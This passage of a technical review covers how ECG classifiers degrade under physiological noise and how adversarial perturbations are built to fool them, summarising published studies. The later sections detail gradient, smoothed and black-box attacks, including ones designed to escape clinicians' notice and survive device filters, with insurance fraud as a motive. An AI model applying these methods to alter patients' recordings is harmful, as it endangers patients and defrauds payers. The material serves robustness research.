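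The errors were mostly missed atrial fibrillation. The paper reports false negative rates of 3.96% for recordings without a noise flag and 7.06% for those with one. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of recordings only if the denominator includes healthy people as well as those with atrial fibrillation. If so, the network missed 106 of 1,097 cases (9.7%) in unflagged recordings and 59 of 417 (14.1%) in flagged ones. False alarms were very rare in both groups. The counts imply an overall loss of about three percentage points, slightly more than in the comparison by noise type, and the paper does not explain the difference.

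Bender and colleagues suggest that the network may have mistaken some of the noise for P waves, which would make atrial fibrillation look normal. This is the reverse of the error in the tense-arm example. Both errors are plausible because a bump between beats can match a template for either P waves or f waves. Which error is more common depends on the training and on the probability threshold for reporting atrial fibrillation. A high threshold reduces false alarms but makes noise more likely to cause a missed case.

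The comparison probably understates the effect of noise, since a recording without a flag may still be noisy. Bender and colleagues measured SNR directly to check this, but found no clear difference between flagged and unflagged recordings. However, their measure counted only frequencies from 0.66 to 2.5 Hz as signal, the range of expected heart rates in atrial fibrillation. Most of the energy of a QRS complex lies above that range, so it counted as noise. This is why every recording had a negative SNR, from −33 to −8 dB, and why the measure is a poor check on the experts' flags.

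### Why the results differ

The gap between a loss of two or three points and a loss of 0.3 in F1 has at least four likely causes.

The best-supported explanation is training data. The Brazilian network was trained from scratch on more than two million ECGs, almost certainly including many noisy ones. Venton's networks were each trained on about 2,000 ECGs, and only the final part of each network was trained on ECGs. When Venton and colleagues added noise to the training data, keeping the network and the number of recordings the same, most of the loss in performance disappeared. Other developers now include noise from the start. For example, *TolerantECG* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) trains a convolutional encoder with recorded noise at −10 to 0 dB.

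Noise level probably explains much of the rest. Venton and Aston's worst case was a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 to 5 dB. Hospital recordings are usually much cleaner, so many of the flagged PTB-XL recordings are probably well above 5 dB.

The number of leads matters too. Bender and colleagues gave their network all twelve, and most flagged recordings had noise in only some of them. A network can then find P waves in a cleaner lead. Venton's images came from lead II alone, so noise in that lead affected the network's entire input.

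The tasks also differed in difficulty. Atrial fibrillation alters both the P waves and the RR intervals, and the intervals can remain measurable in heavy noise. Venton's networks also had to recognise ST depression, which cannot be detected from the rhythm. Attractors also discard the heart rate, which may help explain why they lost about twice as much as scalograms.

The two groups' experiments differed in all four respects, so they do not isolate the effect of each. A useful test would be to add recorded noise to PTB-XL at known SNRs and run the Brazilian network on it, first with twelve leads and then with one.

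### Newer tests

Tests from 2025 and 2026 cover more kinds of network, but few used recorded noise. Ashhad and colleagues built a beat classifier called UAMAC. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026), by Li, Fang and colleagues, presents another beat classifier, built around a language model. DCGCNet, an atrial fibrillation detector, is by a different team, the Li and colleagues who developed the codebook-based framework. *TRACE* (2026) presents an interpretable ECG model and includes three purely convolutional networks in its comparison tests.

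| System | Design | Noise in the test |
|---|---|---|
| UAMAC | recurrent network and vision transformer | recorded muscle, electrode motion and baseline noise; Gaussian noise |
| DeepArrhythmia | language model with an ECG encoder and measuring tools | Gaussian noise; synthetic baseline wander |
| DCGCNet | convolutional encoders, codebooks and graph attention | synthetic baseline wander, mains hum and muscle artefact |
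| FCN, ResNet1D, Inception1D | purely convolutional | Gaussian noise; synthetic baseline wander |

Gaussian noise consists of independent random values. It is easy to generate and control, but it has no bursts or false beats. By the template calculation above, it should be one of the easier kinds of noise for a network to handle.

UAMAC is the only one of these systems that its developers tested with recorded noise, at 15 to 0 dB. It combines the outputs of its two networks according to each network's confidence. This worked better than two simpler methods under Gaussian noise and all three types of recorded noise. Because the test compares ways of combining networks, it provides little evidence about convolution. Ashhad and colleagues trained a plain convolutional network that reached 98.1% accuracy on clean MIT-BIH beats, but they did not report its performance under noise.

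That 98.1% may also be too high. Ashhad and colleagues split the data 80–20 but do not say whether they kept each patient's beats on one side of the split. The DeepArrhythmia team tested another convolutional network with and without this separation. The network found 90.0% of supraventricular ectopic beats when beats from the same patients could appear in both training and test data, but 9.7% when the patients were separate.

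The two Venton studies from 2021 therefore remain the clearest evidence on how purely convolutional networks perform under recorded muscle artefact or electrode motion artefact. In *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026) add recorded electrode motion artefact to PTB-XL and classify the recordings with a convolutional network. But they test noise together with diseases absent from the network's training data, so their results don't isolate the effect of noise.

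### Baseline wander with and without a filter

Baseline wander did little harm in Venton and colleagues' experiment or Bender and colleagues' data. Similarly, DeepArrhythmia's micro F1, which weights every beat equally, fell only from 0.848 to 0.843 at 6 dB of synthetic wander. Its designers credit a median filter that removes drift before classification.

*TRACE* reports the opposite for the three convolutional networks. These are its macro F1 scores:

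| Network | Dataset | Clean | Gaussian noise | Baseline wander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | PTB-XL | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| ResNet1D | PTB-XL | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Inception1D | PTB-XL | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| FCN | CPSC 2018 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| ResNet1D | CPSC 2018 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Inception1D | CPSC 2018 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

The main reason is that the experimenters added the noise, a 0.2 Hz wave, after filtering and normalisation. Every training recording had passed through a filter that removes frequencies below 0.5 Hz, so the networks had not been trained on this kind of disturbance, which the filter would normally have removed. The scores therefore measure the performance of the network alone, not of the whole system as a hospital would use it.

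Drift can do so much damage because it shifts the response of any template whose weights don't sum to zero. Over a twentieth of a second, slow drift is almost a constant, c, so it changes a template's response by about c times the sum of the weights. When that sum isn't zero, drift pushes the template's responses up for a while and then down, and can carry them across the threshold in both directions. Training on filtered recordings does not favor weights that sum to zero.

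The table also overstates how much worse drift is than Gaussian noise. The drift had an SNR of about 3 dB and the Gaussian noise about 14 dB, so the drift had more than twelve times the power.

Pretraining on a large dataset did not consistently protect models against drift. ECGFounder, pretrained on more than ten million recordings, fell only from 0.71 to 0.67 on PTB-XL under the same drift. HeartLang, pretrained on about 800,000 recordings, fell from 0.69 to 0.22. The two models also differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training set size. It does show that a model pretrained on hundreds of thousands of recordings can still degrade sharply under drift.

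### Muscle artefact and the strength of the noise

Muscle artefact tends to do more harm than baseline wander when the usual filter is applied or the training data include similar wander. DCGCNet's designers simulated muscle artefact with random noise between 20 and 250 Hz. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random recording with atrial fibrillation gets a higher score than a random normal one. On CPSC 2018, versions of DCGCNet with one component removed had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.95 with simulated muscle artefact and 0.94 to 0.97 with simulated baseline wander. The complete system had an AUC above 0.99 on clean data, which fell only slightly at the same noise level.

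These results are probably too favourable, because DCGCNet was trained on Gaussian noise and on slow waves much like the ones in the test. AUC can also hide a practical failure. If noise raised the atrial fibrillation score of every recording by the same amount, the order of the scores and the AUC would not change, but a program with a fixed threshold would report many more false positives.

The strength of the noise is uncertain too. The paper equates an amplitude ratio of 0.32 with 10 dB, which is right if both amplitudes are root-mean-square (RMS) values, but elsewhere it defines the ratio relative to the ECG's peak-to-peak height. Under that definition, for a trace with a height of 1,200 µV and an RMS amplitude of 200 µV, a drift wave with an amplitude of 0.32 times the height would have an SNR of about −3 dB, making the test far harsher than the stated 10 dB.

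Gaussian noise gives mixed results even when its strength is known. In the *TRACE* tests at 14 dB, ResNet1D's score fell by 0.01 on CPSC 2018 and FCN's fell by 0.08. On the Georgia dataset, Inception1D fell from 0.61 to 0.48. All three are convolutional networks that differ in design but shared a training procedure, so robustness to noise varies among convolutional networks.

### Which classes suffer most

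DeepArrhythmia's noise test gives the clearest breakdown by beat type. It used 5,374 beats from MIT-BIH, in segments chosen to include more abnormal beats than usual. Performance hardly changed when Gaussian noise was added at signal-to-noise ratios down to 12 dB. At 6 dB, the F1 score for ventricular ectopic beats fell from 0.848 to 0.755, while the score for normal beats fell only from 0.916 to 0.899. Scores for supraventricular and fusion beats also fell, and macro F1 dropped from 0.561 to 0.487.

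This seems to contradict Venton and colleagues, who found the largest drop in the normal class. Class sizes explain part of the difference. Suppose a test has 10,000 normal beats and 500 ventricular ones, and noise makes the network call 1% of the normal beats ventricular. With no other errors, the F1 score for normal beats falls by only 0.005, but the score for ventricular beats falls by 0.09, because the network makes 100 false ventricular calls alongside 500 correct ones. Venton's three classes were similar in size, so errors on normal examples would not have lowered another class's score so disproportionately.

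Timing is the other part of the explanation. DeepArrhythmia kept the R-peak positions and RR intervals at their clean values so that the test would measure only the effect of noise on the shape of the trace. Normal beats could then still be recognised by their regular timing, while ventricular beats depend more on the width and shape of the QRS complex. In Venton's images, noise affected all the features at once.

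Keeping the timing clean also excludes false beats, the main danger of electrode motion artefact. The team studied these separately by inserting false R peaks into gaps between real beats, without adding noise to the trace. DeepArrhythmia labelled 52.0% of the false beats ventricular, 11.4% supraventricular and only 34.6% normal. The false peaks also made the labels of the surrounding real beats less accurate. The F1 score fell by 0.302 for real supraventricular beats, compared with 0.028 for normal ones, because a supraventricular beat often has a nearly normal shape and differs mainly in arriving early.

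## Recurrent and rhythm-based classifiers under physiological noise

In a convolutional network, a burst of noise changes only the responses whose receptive fields include it. A recurrent network carries a state forward through the recording, so a burst can also change the labels of later beats, even where the trace is clean. Rhythm-based classifiers have a related weakness because they rely on RR intervals, and one falsely detected or missed beat changes the intervals around it.

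### How a burst reaches later beats

A recurrent network computes each state from the previous state and the new input, so hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). If noise alters the input x₅, it also alters the state h₅, which makes h₆ wrong even when x₆ is clean. If each update multiplies a small error by 0.8, about a tenth of it remains after ten steps. If the factor is above 1, the error grows until the network's nonlinear function limits it.

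An LSTM adds a second store, the cell state c, and three gates with values between 0 and 1:

cₜ = kₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·zₜ

hₜ = oₜ·tanh(cₜ)

Here zₜ is the new content, the forget gate kₜ sets how much of the old cell state stays, the input gate iₜ sets how much new content enters, and the output gate oₜ sets how much of the result passes on. The network computes zₜ and all three gates from xₜ and hₜ₋₁.

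Suppose an LSTM takes one step per beat, and one number in its cell state tracks how irregular the rhythm has been. An electrode jolt adds an error to that number. After ten clean beats, 0.1% of the error remains if the forget gate stays at 0.5, 35% if it stays at 0.9, and 90% if it stays at 0.99. Correct information about the rhythm fades at the same rate, so an LSTM that retains more information from early beats also retains more of their errors.

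The input gate can keep out much of the error. If it drops to 0.1 during the burst, only a tenth of the false content enters. But the network computes this gate from the noisy input, and training on clean data doesn't teach it to close the gate on noise. An artifact shaped like a ventricular beat will then probably open the gate as a real one would. The error also enters hₜ, which helps set the next gates, so a burst can change how much of the following beats the network retains.

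A longer recording helps if it adds enough clean signal. When a network classifies a recording from its last state, the effect of a noise burst in the first few seconds has more time to fade than that of a burst just before the end. A network that averages its states gives a one-second burst less weight in a minute of signal than in ten seconds. Bidirectional recurrent networks also process the recording from end to start. A burst can then affect the beats on both sides of it, but each of those beats also has a state from the other pass, computed before that pass reaches the burst.

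A convolutional network's limited window stops this spread. If each final response covers two seconds of trace, a burst cannot change any response centred more than a second before it starts or after it ends, unless the program normalises the whole recording together. The burst may still change the final diagnosis, which combines all the responses. Vektarytė, Juškevičius and Bernatavičienė (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that convolutional networks are better at finding features within a heartbeat, while atrial fibrillation appears across several beats. A two-second window may hold only two or three beats, too few to judge whether a rhythm is irregular.

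### One wrong beat in a regular rhythm

If a heart beats every 800 milliseconds (ms), a false beat halfway between two real ones splits one interval into two of 400 ms, and a missed beat merges two intervals into one of 1,600 ms.

Three common measures show how irregular the rhythm then looks. Gupta and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Interpretable RR Interval-Based ECG Rhythm Abnormality Detection*, define SDNN as the standard deviation of the RR intervals, RMSSD as the root mean square of the differences between successive intervals, and pNN50 as the percentage of those differences that exceed 50 ms. For comparison, Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Signal processing and feature selection preprocessing for classification in noisy healthcare data*, give averages for 10,541 clean 30-second segments with atrial fibrillation and 16,384 without it. The first three rows below apply the definitions to 24 seconds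 of the 800 ms rhythm, with any error in the middle:

| Recording | SDNN | RMSSD | pNN50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| regular rhythm, all beats correct | 0 ms | 0 ms | 0% |
| one false beat | 100 ms | 103 ms | 7% |
| one missed beat | 149 ms | 214 ms | 7% |
| average without atrial fibrillation | 50 ms | 80 ms | 14% |
| average with atrial fibrillation | 150 ms | 200 ms | 73% |

A single missed beat is enough to give a regular rhythm the SDNN and RMSSD of atrial fibrillation. Its pNN50 stays low because pNN50 is the percentage of differences between successive RR intervals that exceed 50 ms, regardless of by how much, and one missed beat affects only two of these differences.

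Simulated errors gave similar results. In *Anti-interference Ability Analysis for Common Atrial Fibrillation Features*, Li, Zhou and colleagues shifted up to 15 beats or removed up to nine from 30-beat episodes. SDNN and RMSSD were robust to shifted beats but not to missed ones. Six other measures, including pNN50 and the shortest RR interval, were robust to both, but neither experiment inserted extra beats. In the example above, one false beat cuts the shortest interval from 800 to 400 ms, below the average of 440 ms for atrial fibrillation in the data of Li, Liu and colleagues. The shortest interval is therefore a poor measure where electrode motion artefact is common.

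The errors also leave patterns that a classifier could learn to recognise. In a regular rhythm, the two short intervals around a false beat add up to one normal interval, and a missed beat leaves an interval twice the normal length. Atrial fibrillation would produce either pattern only by chance. *Investigating the Generalizability of ECG Noise Detection Across Diverse Data Sources* (2025) reports that measures of heart-rate variability alone identified noisy segments with over 90% average accuracy, even on datasets not used in training. Distinguishing noise from atrial fibrillation may be harder, since both make the intervals irregular.

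### Detecting atrial fibrillation from noisy intervals

PhysioNet divides atrial fibrillation detectors into those that look for missing P waves or f waves and those that analyse the timing of ventricular beats. The first kind can be very accurate, but only on recordings with little noise. Logan and Healey's *Robust Detection of Atrial Fibrillation for a Long Term Telemonitoring System* therefore uses the variance of the RR intervals, on the grounds that muscle artefact disturbs the QRS complex least. This works as long as the software can find the R peaks.

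Earlier studies of atrial fibrillation detection had usually taken the RR intervals from beats marked by hand, so their results left out the errors of automatic beat detection. In *Impact of the presence of noise on RR interval-based atrial fibrillation detection*, Oster and Clifford (2015) found that accuracy fell linearly as the SNR decreased. Accuracy stayed above 95% when they analysed only segments with a median signal-quality score above 0.8, but that figure does not cover the segments they excluded.

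Both also worked on a more detailed study by Li, Liu and colleagues. The team trained classifiers on 14 measures of the RR intervals, using clean segments from 23 recordings. They then tested the classifiers on 221,971 segments from 84 other recordings, with simulated muscle artefact added at 24 to −3 dB. Three programs, jqrs, gqrs and wqrs, found the beats. The table gives results for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Sensitivity is the share of atrial fibrillation segments that it flagged, and specificity is the share of other segments that it left unflagged.

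| Added noise | Sensitivity, jqrs | Specificity, jqrs | Specificity, gqrs | Specificity, wqrs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.1% | 93.5% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| 12 dB | 98.0% | 93.1% | 90.3% | 74.7% |
| 6 dB | 97.7% | 91.0% | 84.6% | 18.1% |
| 3 dB | 97.9% | 81.6% | 70.9% | 0.4% |
| 0 dB | 97.5% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| −3 dB | 98.4% | 31.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Noise made the classifier mistake other rhythms for atrial fibrillation. Its steady sensitivity does not show robustness, because a classifier that labels every segment atrial fibrillation never misses a case. With wqrs at 0 dB, the classifier labeled almost every segment that way, and its accuracy of 53.4% matched the share of test segments with atrial fibrillation.

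Such a loss of specificity would make the detector nearly useless for screening. Suppose someone wearing a patch is in atrial fibrillation for 20 out of 1,000 segments. With jqrs, the classifier would find nearly all 20 both with no added noise and at 0 dB, but false alarms would rise from about 64 to about 374.

Much of the loss was avoidable, because most of the recordings at 6 dB still held the information needed to rule out atrial fibrillation. Specificity on these recordings was 91.0% with jqrs but 18.1% with wqrs, the program on which Logan and Healey had built their detector. A majority vote of the three programs did worse than jqrs alone at 0 dB, with a specificity of 34.5% compared with 61.8%. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that gqrs and wqrs respond to artefacts in similar ways, in which case they would often outvote jqrs when it was right.

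The type of classifier mattered less than the choice of beat detector, but it changed the balance between sensitivity and specificity. A support vector machine, which separates the two classes with a boundary as far as possible from both, had a specificity of 72.0% with jqrs at 0 dB, but its sensitivity fell to 92.2%.

With jqrs, accuracy fell only from 95.9% without added noise to 95.5% at 9 dB, but then dropped to 81.0% at 0 dB. With wqrs, it was already falling at 24 dB. The shape of the decline therefore depends on the beat detector, and the linear decline that Oster and Clifford found may not occur with other programs.

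These errors are the opposite of those made by the convolutional network that Bender and colleagues tested, which mostly missed atrial fibrillation in noisy recordings. They are closer to the result of Venton and colleagues, whose networks' performance dropped most on normal ECGs.

Several newer studies add errors directly to the intervals or to the measures computed from them. In *Acceptable Heart Rate Variability Inaccuracy for Reliable Atrial Fibrillation Continuous Monitoring*, Mula, Zangroniz and colleagues added random errors to the intervals in six public datasets. Errors of up to 3, 6 or 12 beats per minute had little effect, while errors of up to 10% of the heart rate lowered the F1 score by more than 30%. The size of the errors alone cannot explain this difference, because 10% of 80 beats per minute is only 8, below the 12 that had little effect. Gupta and Bhatnagar added Gaussian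 noise to the computed measures. This is a poor substitute for a noisy ECG, because a missed beat raises SDNN and RMSSD together.

Zhao, Kaisti and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Feature-Based Atrial Fibrillation Detection Under Varying Signal Quality* that the most useful measures changed with the level of noise, so those chosen on good recordings were not always among the best on poor ones. Their data came from photoplethysmography, which tracks the pulse with light, so the same may not hold for ECGs.

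### Few direct comparisons between architectures

A fair comparison would give recurrent, convolutional and combined networks the same training, the same ECGs and the same noise, and score their diagnoses. Published experiments come close, but each lacks something important.

Some studies test how well networks recognise noise rather than arrhythmias. Rahman, Pal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Robustness of Deep Learning models in electrocardiogram noise detection and classification*. Monteiro, Dias and Gamboa, in *Assessing Electrocardiogram Quality*, used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM, to identify types of noise. Because a noise detector has to respond strongly to noise and an arrhythmia classifier should respond to it as little as possible, success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other.

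Sanjana, Sowmya and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for heart rate variability in ECG signal*, trained a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, a GRU and two convolutional networks on the same CinC 2017 data. The five networks classified between 73% and 89% of noisy segments as normal, but the segments had no rhythm labels, so there is no way to tell which classifications were right. The inputs were 169 measures of heart-rate variability and signal quality, not the ECG trace. The paper's parameter counts imply that the recurrent networks received all the measures in a single time step, in which case their recurrent state would have carried no information from beat to beat.

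The best-controlled experiment is by Vektarytė and colleagues. They trained three atrial fibrillation detectors on one database and tested them on another, with and without recorded muscle artefact, electrode motion artefact and baseline wander from PhysioNet:

| Detector | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CTRhythm | convolution, then a transformer | best on clean ECGs, most vulnerable to noise |
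| MFEGNet | convolution with noise-suppressing blocks, then a GRU | most resilient to noise |
| MGCNet | two convolutional branches, one with a bidirectional GRU | between the other two under noise |

All three detectors became substantially worse under noise. The two with GRUs held up better than the one with a transformer, which compares all parts of the recording with one another and has no state that passes from step to step. This is weak evidence for recurrence, because MFEGNet was designed to suppress noise and the three detectors differ in many other ways. The experiment also included no purely convolutional network and no LSTM.

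Two studies that do include LSTMs have other problems. *Deep Learning Approach for Automatic Heartbeat Classification* reports that an LSTM combined with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs the signal, was more accurate than convolutional networks under muscle artefact. The convolutional results come from other papers, which used different numbers of beats, and the improvement may come from the autoencoder, which filters the signal. Sun, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *An Arrhythmia Classification Model Based on a CNN-LSTM-SE Algorithm*, compared an LSTM with convolutional-LSTM networks on the same data, but removed the noise first.

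Differences in robustness caused by training can also be mistaken for effects of architecture. *Self-supervised representation learning from 12-lead ECG data* (2021) reports that most models pretrained on unlabelled ECGs were more robust to physiological noise than the same models trained from scratch, especially when the pretraining included typical ECG noise. The evidence therefore does not support ranking recurrent, convolutional and combined networks by their robustness to noise.

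### xECG, a current recurrent design

xECG is a general-purpose ECG model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues (2025), in *BenchECG and xECG*, built it from the xLSTM, an extended LSTM. The xLSTM has a larger memory, part of which is a matrix, and exponential gates, whose values can exceed 1. A new input can therefore outweigh everything already stored. This could help the network replace an error quickly once the signal is clean, but it could also let a burst of noise displace correct information. xECG is bidirectional as well, so a burst can affect its states on both sides.

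The design works well on long recordings. xECG had an AUC of 0.932 for detecting sleep apnoea (pauses in breathing) from overnight ECGs, compared with 0.702 for the next-best pretrained model. The other pretrained models processed only ten seconds of signal at a time, so the result shows the value of a longer context, but not whether xECG recovers from noise within that context.

Lunelli and colleagues pretrained xECG with what they call physiologically realistic perturbations, which may have made it more robust. But none of the ten tasks in BenchECG, the benchmark they published with it, measures how much performance falls when noise is added to clean recordings. The closest task is finding R peaks in 100 recordings of 20 people during intense exercise. There are no clean recordings of the same heartbeats for comparison, so any errors could come from noise, from the faster heart rate or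 from the fact that xECG was trained only on resting ECGs.

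## How adversarial perturbations of ECGs are made

To make an adversarial perturbation n, an attacker has to solve this problem:

maximise L(f(x + n), y), with |nₜ| ≤ ε at every sample t

where f is the network, x the recording, y its correct label, L the loss and ε the size limit. This version is untargeted, because any wrong diagnosis will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong diagnosis in advance, for instance "normal" for a recording with atrial fibrillation. If the network gets x + n wrong, researchers call x + n an adversarial example.

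Attackers use the gradient to find a good perturbation because there are too many possibilities for trial and error. Even if each of 9,000 samples could only go up or down by ε, there would be 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

### Following the gradient

During training, a program calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and runs the same calculation for the input. The result is one number per sample, gₜ, which is the rate at which the loss would change if the voltage at that sample rose. Together these numbers form the gradient, ∇ₓL. For a small perturbation,

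L(f(x + n), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + Σ gₜ·nₜ

Each term in the sum is largest when nₜ has the same sign as gₜ and is as big as the limit allows. The fast gradient sign method does exactly this in one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The sign function turns every positive number into 1 and every negative number into −1. Changing one sample may raise the loss only slightly, but the small increases from thousands of samples add up.

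The approximation only holds near x. The gradient changes as the recording changes, so a single large step can miss a much better perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient before each one:

x'ᵢ = Clip(x'ᵢ₋₁ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x'ᵢ₋₁), y)))

Here α is the step size, and Clip moves any sample that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Han and colleagues started from the unaltered recording and took 20 steps, with ε = 10 and α = 1. A sample therefore reaches the limit after ten steps and stays there if its gradient keeps the same sign, but it can move back if the sign changes. *ECG-ATK-GAN* (2021) lists the version that starts from the unaltered recording separately, as the basic iterative method.

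### From square waves to smooth ones

PGD leaves visible marks on an ECG. The sign function discards the size of each gradient value, so every sample moves by the full step, however little it affects the loss. The perturbation is flat where neighbouring gradient values share a sign and jumps where the sign changes. With ε = 10, two neighbouring samples of the perturbation can differ by 20 units within 1/300 of a second. Han and colleagues call the results square-wave artefacts and consider them physiologically implausible.

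Jumps like these are less obvious in a photograph. *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows two slightly different lists of numbers both as curves and as rows of grey pixels. The difference is much easier to see in the curves.

The attacker could run PGD and smooth the perturbation afterwards. But smoothing averages away rapid changes between up and down, and if the attack depends on them, the network may go back to the correct diagnosis. Han and colleagues put the smoothing inside the optimisation instead, in a method they call smooth adversarial perturbation (SAP). The attacker adjusts a list of numbers, θ, but adds only a smoothed version of it to the recording:

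x_adv(θ) = x + (1/m) · Σ θ ⊛ K(sᵢ, σᵢ)

K(s, σ) is a Gaussian kernel, a list of s weights that add up to 1. The middle weight is the largest, and the others decrease with distance from it, more slowly when σ is larger. The symbol ⊛ means convolution, which here replaces each value of θ with a weighted average of that value and its neighbours. Han and colleagues averaged the results of m = 5 kernels with widths from 5 to 19 samples (about 17 to 63 milliseconds).

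PGD then runs on θ:

θᵢ = Clip(θᵢ₋₁ + α · sign(∇_θ L(f(x_adv(θᵢ₋₁)), y)))

where Clip keeps every value of θ between −ε and ε. A change in one value of θ now moves up to 19 samples of the trace, so its gradient combines the effects on all of them. The list θ can still jump, but the perturbation cannot. With these five kernels, neighbouring samples of the perturbation can differ by at most about 3.3 units, compared with 20 under PGD. Han and colleagues began with a θ taken from ordinary PGD and ran 40 more steps.

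### How well SAP worked

Han and colleagues tested SAP on a 13-layer convolutional network, using 90% of the public CinC 2017 recordings for training and 10% for testing. On the unaltered test recordings, the network had an accuracy of 0.88 and an average F1 score of 0.87 for the three rhythm classes. For recordings with atrial fibrillation, the goal was to make the network label them "normal", an error that could leave a patient untreated and at risk of a stroke. For the other classes, any wrong label counted as a success.

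The attack's 74% success rate would cut the network's accuracy to about 0.23, if the recordings the network had already misclassified stayed wrong, far below the 0.60 that a program would score by always answering "normal". Medical Xpress (2020) reported the 74% as the share of normal ECGs that the network mistook for atrial fibrillation, but the figure covers all four classes. In the examples that Han and colleagues published, the network gave its wrong diagnoses with 100% confidence, so a rule that refers low-confidence cases to a doctor would have missed them.

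The two clinicians, who had judged nearly all the altered traces to be of the same class as the originals, were also shown 100 pairs of original and altered traces and tried to pick out the altered one. They were right 95% of the time for PGD and 62% for SAP, compared with 50% for guessing. On the SAP traces, the cardiac electrophysiologist scored 65% and the other clinician 59%. The electrophysiologist's score is three standard deviations above guessing, so the SAP traces were probably distinguishable from the originals, though hard to spot. A doctor in ordinary practice would probably do worse, with no original for comparison and no reason to suspect tampering.

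### ECGadv and the shape of a perturbation

Chen and colleagues made smoothness part of what the attacker minimises. Their attack is targeted and has no fixed size limit. It looks for the altered recording with the smallest value of

D(x, x_adv) + c · max(0, Z_other − Z_target)

Z_target is the network's score for the diagnosis the attacker wants, before the network converts its scores into probabilities, and Z_other is the highest score among the remaining classes. The second term drops to zero once Z_target exceeds Z_other. D measures how different the two traces look, and c balances the two aims.

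A common choice for D is the sum of the squared changes, but people comparing curves pay more attention to overall shape. Chen and colleagues therefore used the variance of the steps between neighbouring samples of the perturbation δ:

D_smooth = var(δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁)

Suppose one perturbation alternates between +10 and −10 at every sample, and another is a slow wave of the same amplitude that takes 60 samples per cycle. Their average squared changes are 100 and 50, so they are fairly similar by the usual measure, but their smoothness scores are 400 and about 0.55. A constant shift or a steady slope scores zero, so the smoothness score hardly penalises slow drift. This suits an attacker because people who read ECGs are used to seeing baseline wander.

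Chen and colleagues attacked a public 34-layer network trained for the CinC 2017 classes. For each of 1,300 recordings that the network classified correctly, they tried to change its output to each of the three wrong classes. With the smoothness measure, all but one of the 3,900 attempts succeeded. Han and colleagues capped the size of the perturbation, while Chen and colleagues let it grow until the attack worked, so this result does not show that ECGadv is a stronger attack than SAP.

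Chen and colleagues also had three cardiologists diagnose 48 shuffled traces, 12 original and 36 altered. The cardiologists gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original. They judged each trace separately, which avoids the main weakness of Han and colleagues' side-by-side comparison, though 12 originals is a small sample. The cardiologists noticed some of the changes but attributed them to instrument noise. Most of the changes were in the valleys of the trace, while the cardiologists based their diagnoses on the intervals between peaks.

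### Unknown timing and device filters

The attacks described so far alter a stored recording. Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who adds the perturbation while the device is recording. This attacker does not know exactly when the recording starts, and the device filters whatever it picks up.

Chen and colleagues dealt with the timing by averaging the loss over many random shifts of the perturbation, so the attack could not depend on lining up with a particular beat. They dealt with the filters by removing everything below 0.05 Hz and at the mains frequencies of 50 and 60 Hz from the perturbation during the optimisation. The device would have removed those frequencies, so the attack had to work without them.

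Chen and colleagues built each perturbation from one recording and added it to 100 others of the same class, at 200 random shifts. The average success rate was between 97% and 100%, depending on the original and target classes. For most pairs of classes, the success rate fell considerably as they shortened the perturbation from 30 seconds to 5. Wiedeman and Wang describe an even more general kind, universal perturbations, which can fool a network when added to any input.

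These success rates are probably optimistic. Chen and colleagues lacked the equipment for a physical test, so they simulated the shifts and filters in software. They also set a minimum size for these perturbations so that they would work on more recordings, and the cardiologists did not review the results. Some of the perturbations may therefore have changed a recording's correct label.

### Attacks that use only the network's answers

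The fast gradient sign method, PGD, SAP and ECGadv are white-box attacks, which means the attacker needs the network's weights to calculate the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the network's outputs.

One approach is to train a substitute network on the target's answers, attack the substitute, and hope that the same perturbation fools the target. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, tested how well perturbations transfer between networks that classify medical images. They calculated each perturbation on one network and tried it on another of the same design, which they had trained separately:

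| Images | No attack | Transferred attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| retinal photographs | 91.0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| chest X-rays | 94.9% | 15.1% | 0% |
| skin photographs | 87.6% | 37.9% | 0% |

The percentages are the target network's accuracy. Keeping the weights secret helped in two of the three tasks, but not enough to make any of the networks usable under attack. An attacker who had to guess the network's design would probably succeed less often. The results for images may not apply to ECGs.

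The boundary attack, one of two black-box attacks in *ECG-ATK-GAN*, needs no substitute model. The attacker starts with a recording altered so heavily that the network already misclassifies it, then moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping only the steps that leave it misclassified. The result is close to the original, just past the boundary where the network's diagnosis changes. HopSkipJump, the other attack, needs far fewer queries. At the boundary, the attacker tries small random changes and notes which ones keep the diagnosis wrong. Those changes tend to point away from the correct diagnosis, so their average gives a rough estimate of the gradient's direction.

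The number of queries matters because a network's owner can limit them or notice thousands of nearly identical recordings. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models* describes black-box attacks that use a limited number of queries to a heart-rhythm classifier. The changes were slightly noticeable in the median trace and nearly impossible to see in the best one. An attacker who can choose among many recordings needs only the best result, but one who has to alter a particular patient's ECG should expect a result closer to the median.

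### Who might gain, and what they would need

Most proposed motives involve money. Finlayson and his co-authors made this case in their 2018 paper and again in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019). If an insurer pays for a procedure only when a network confirms the diagnosis, a dishonest clinic could alter the recordings it submits until the network outputs that diagnosis.

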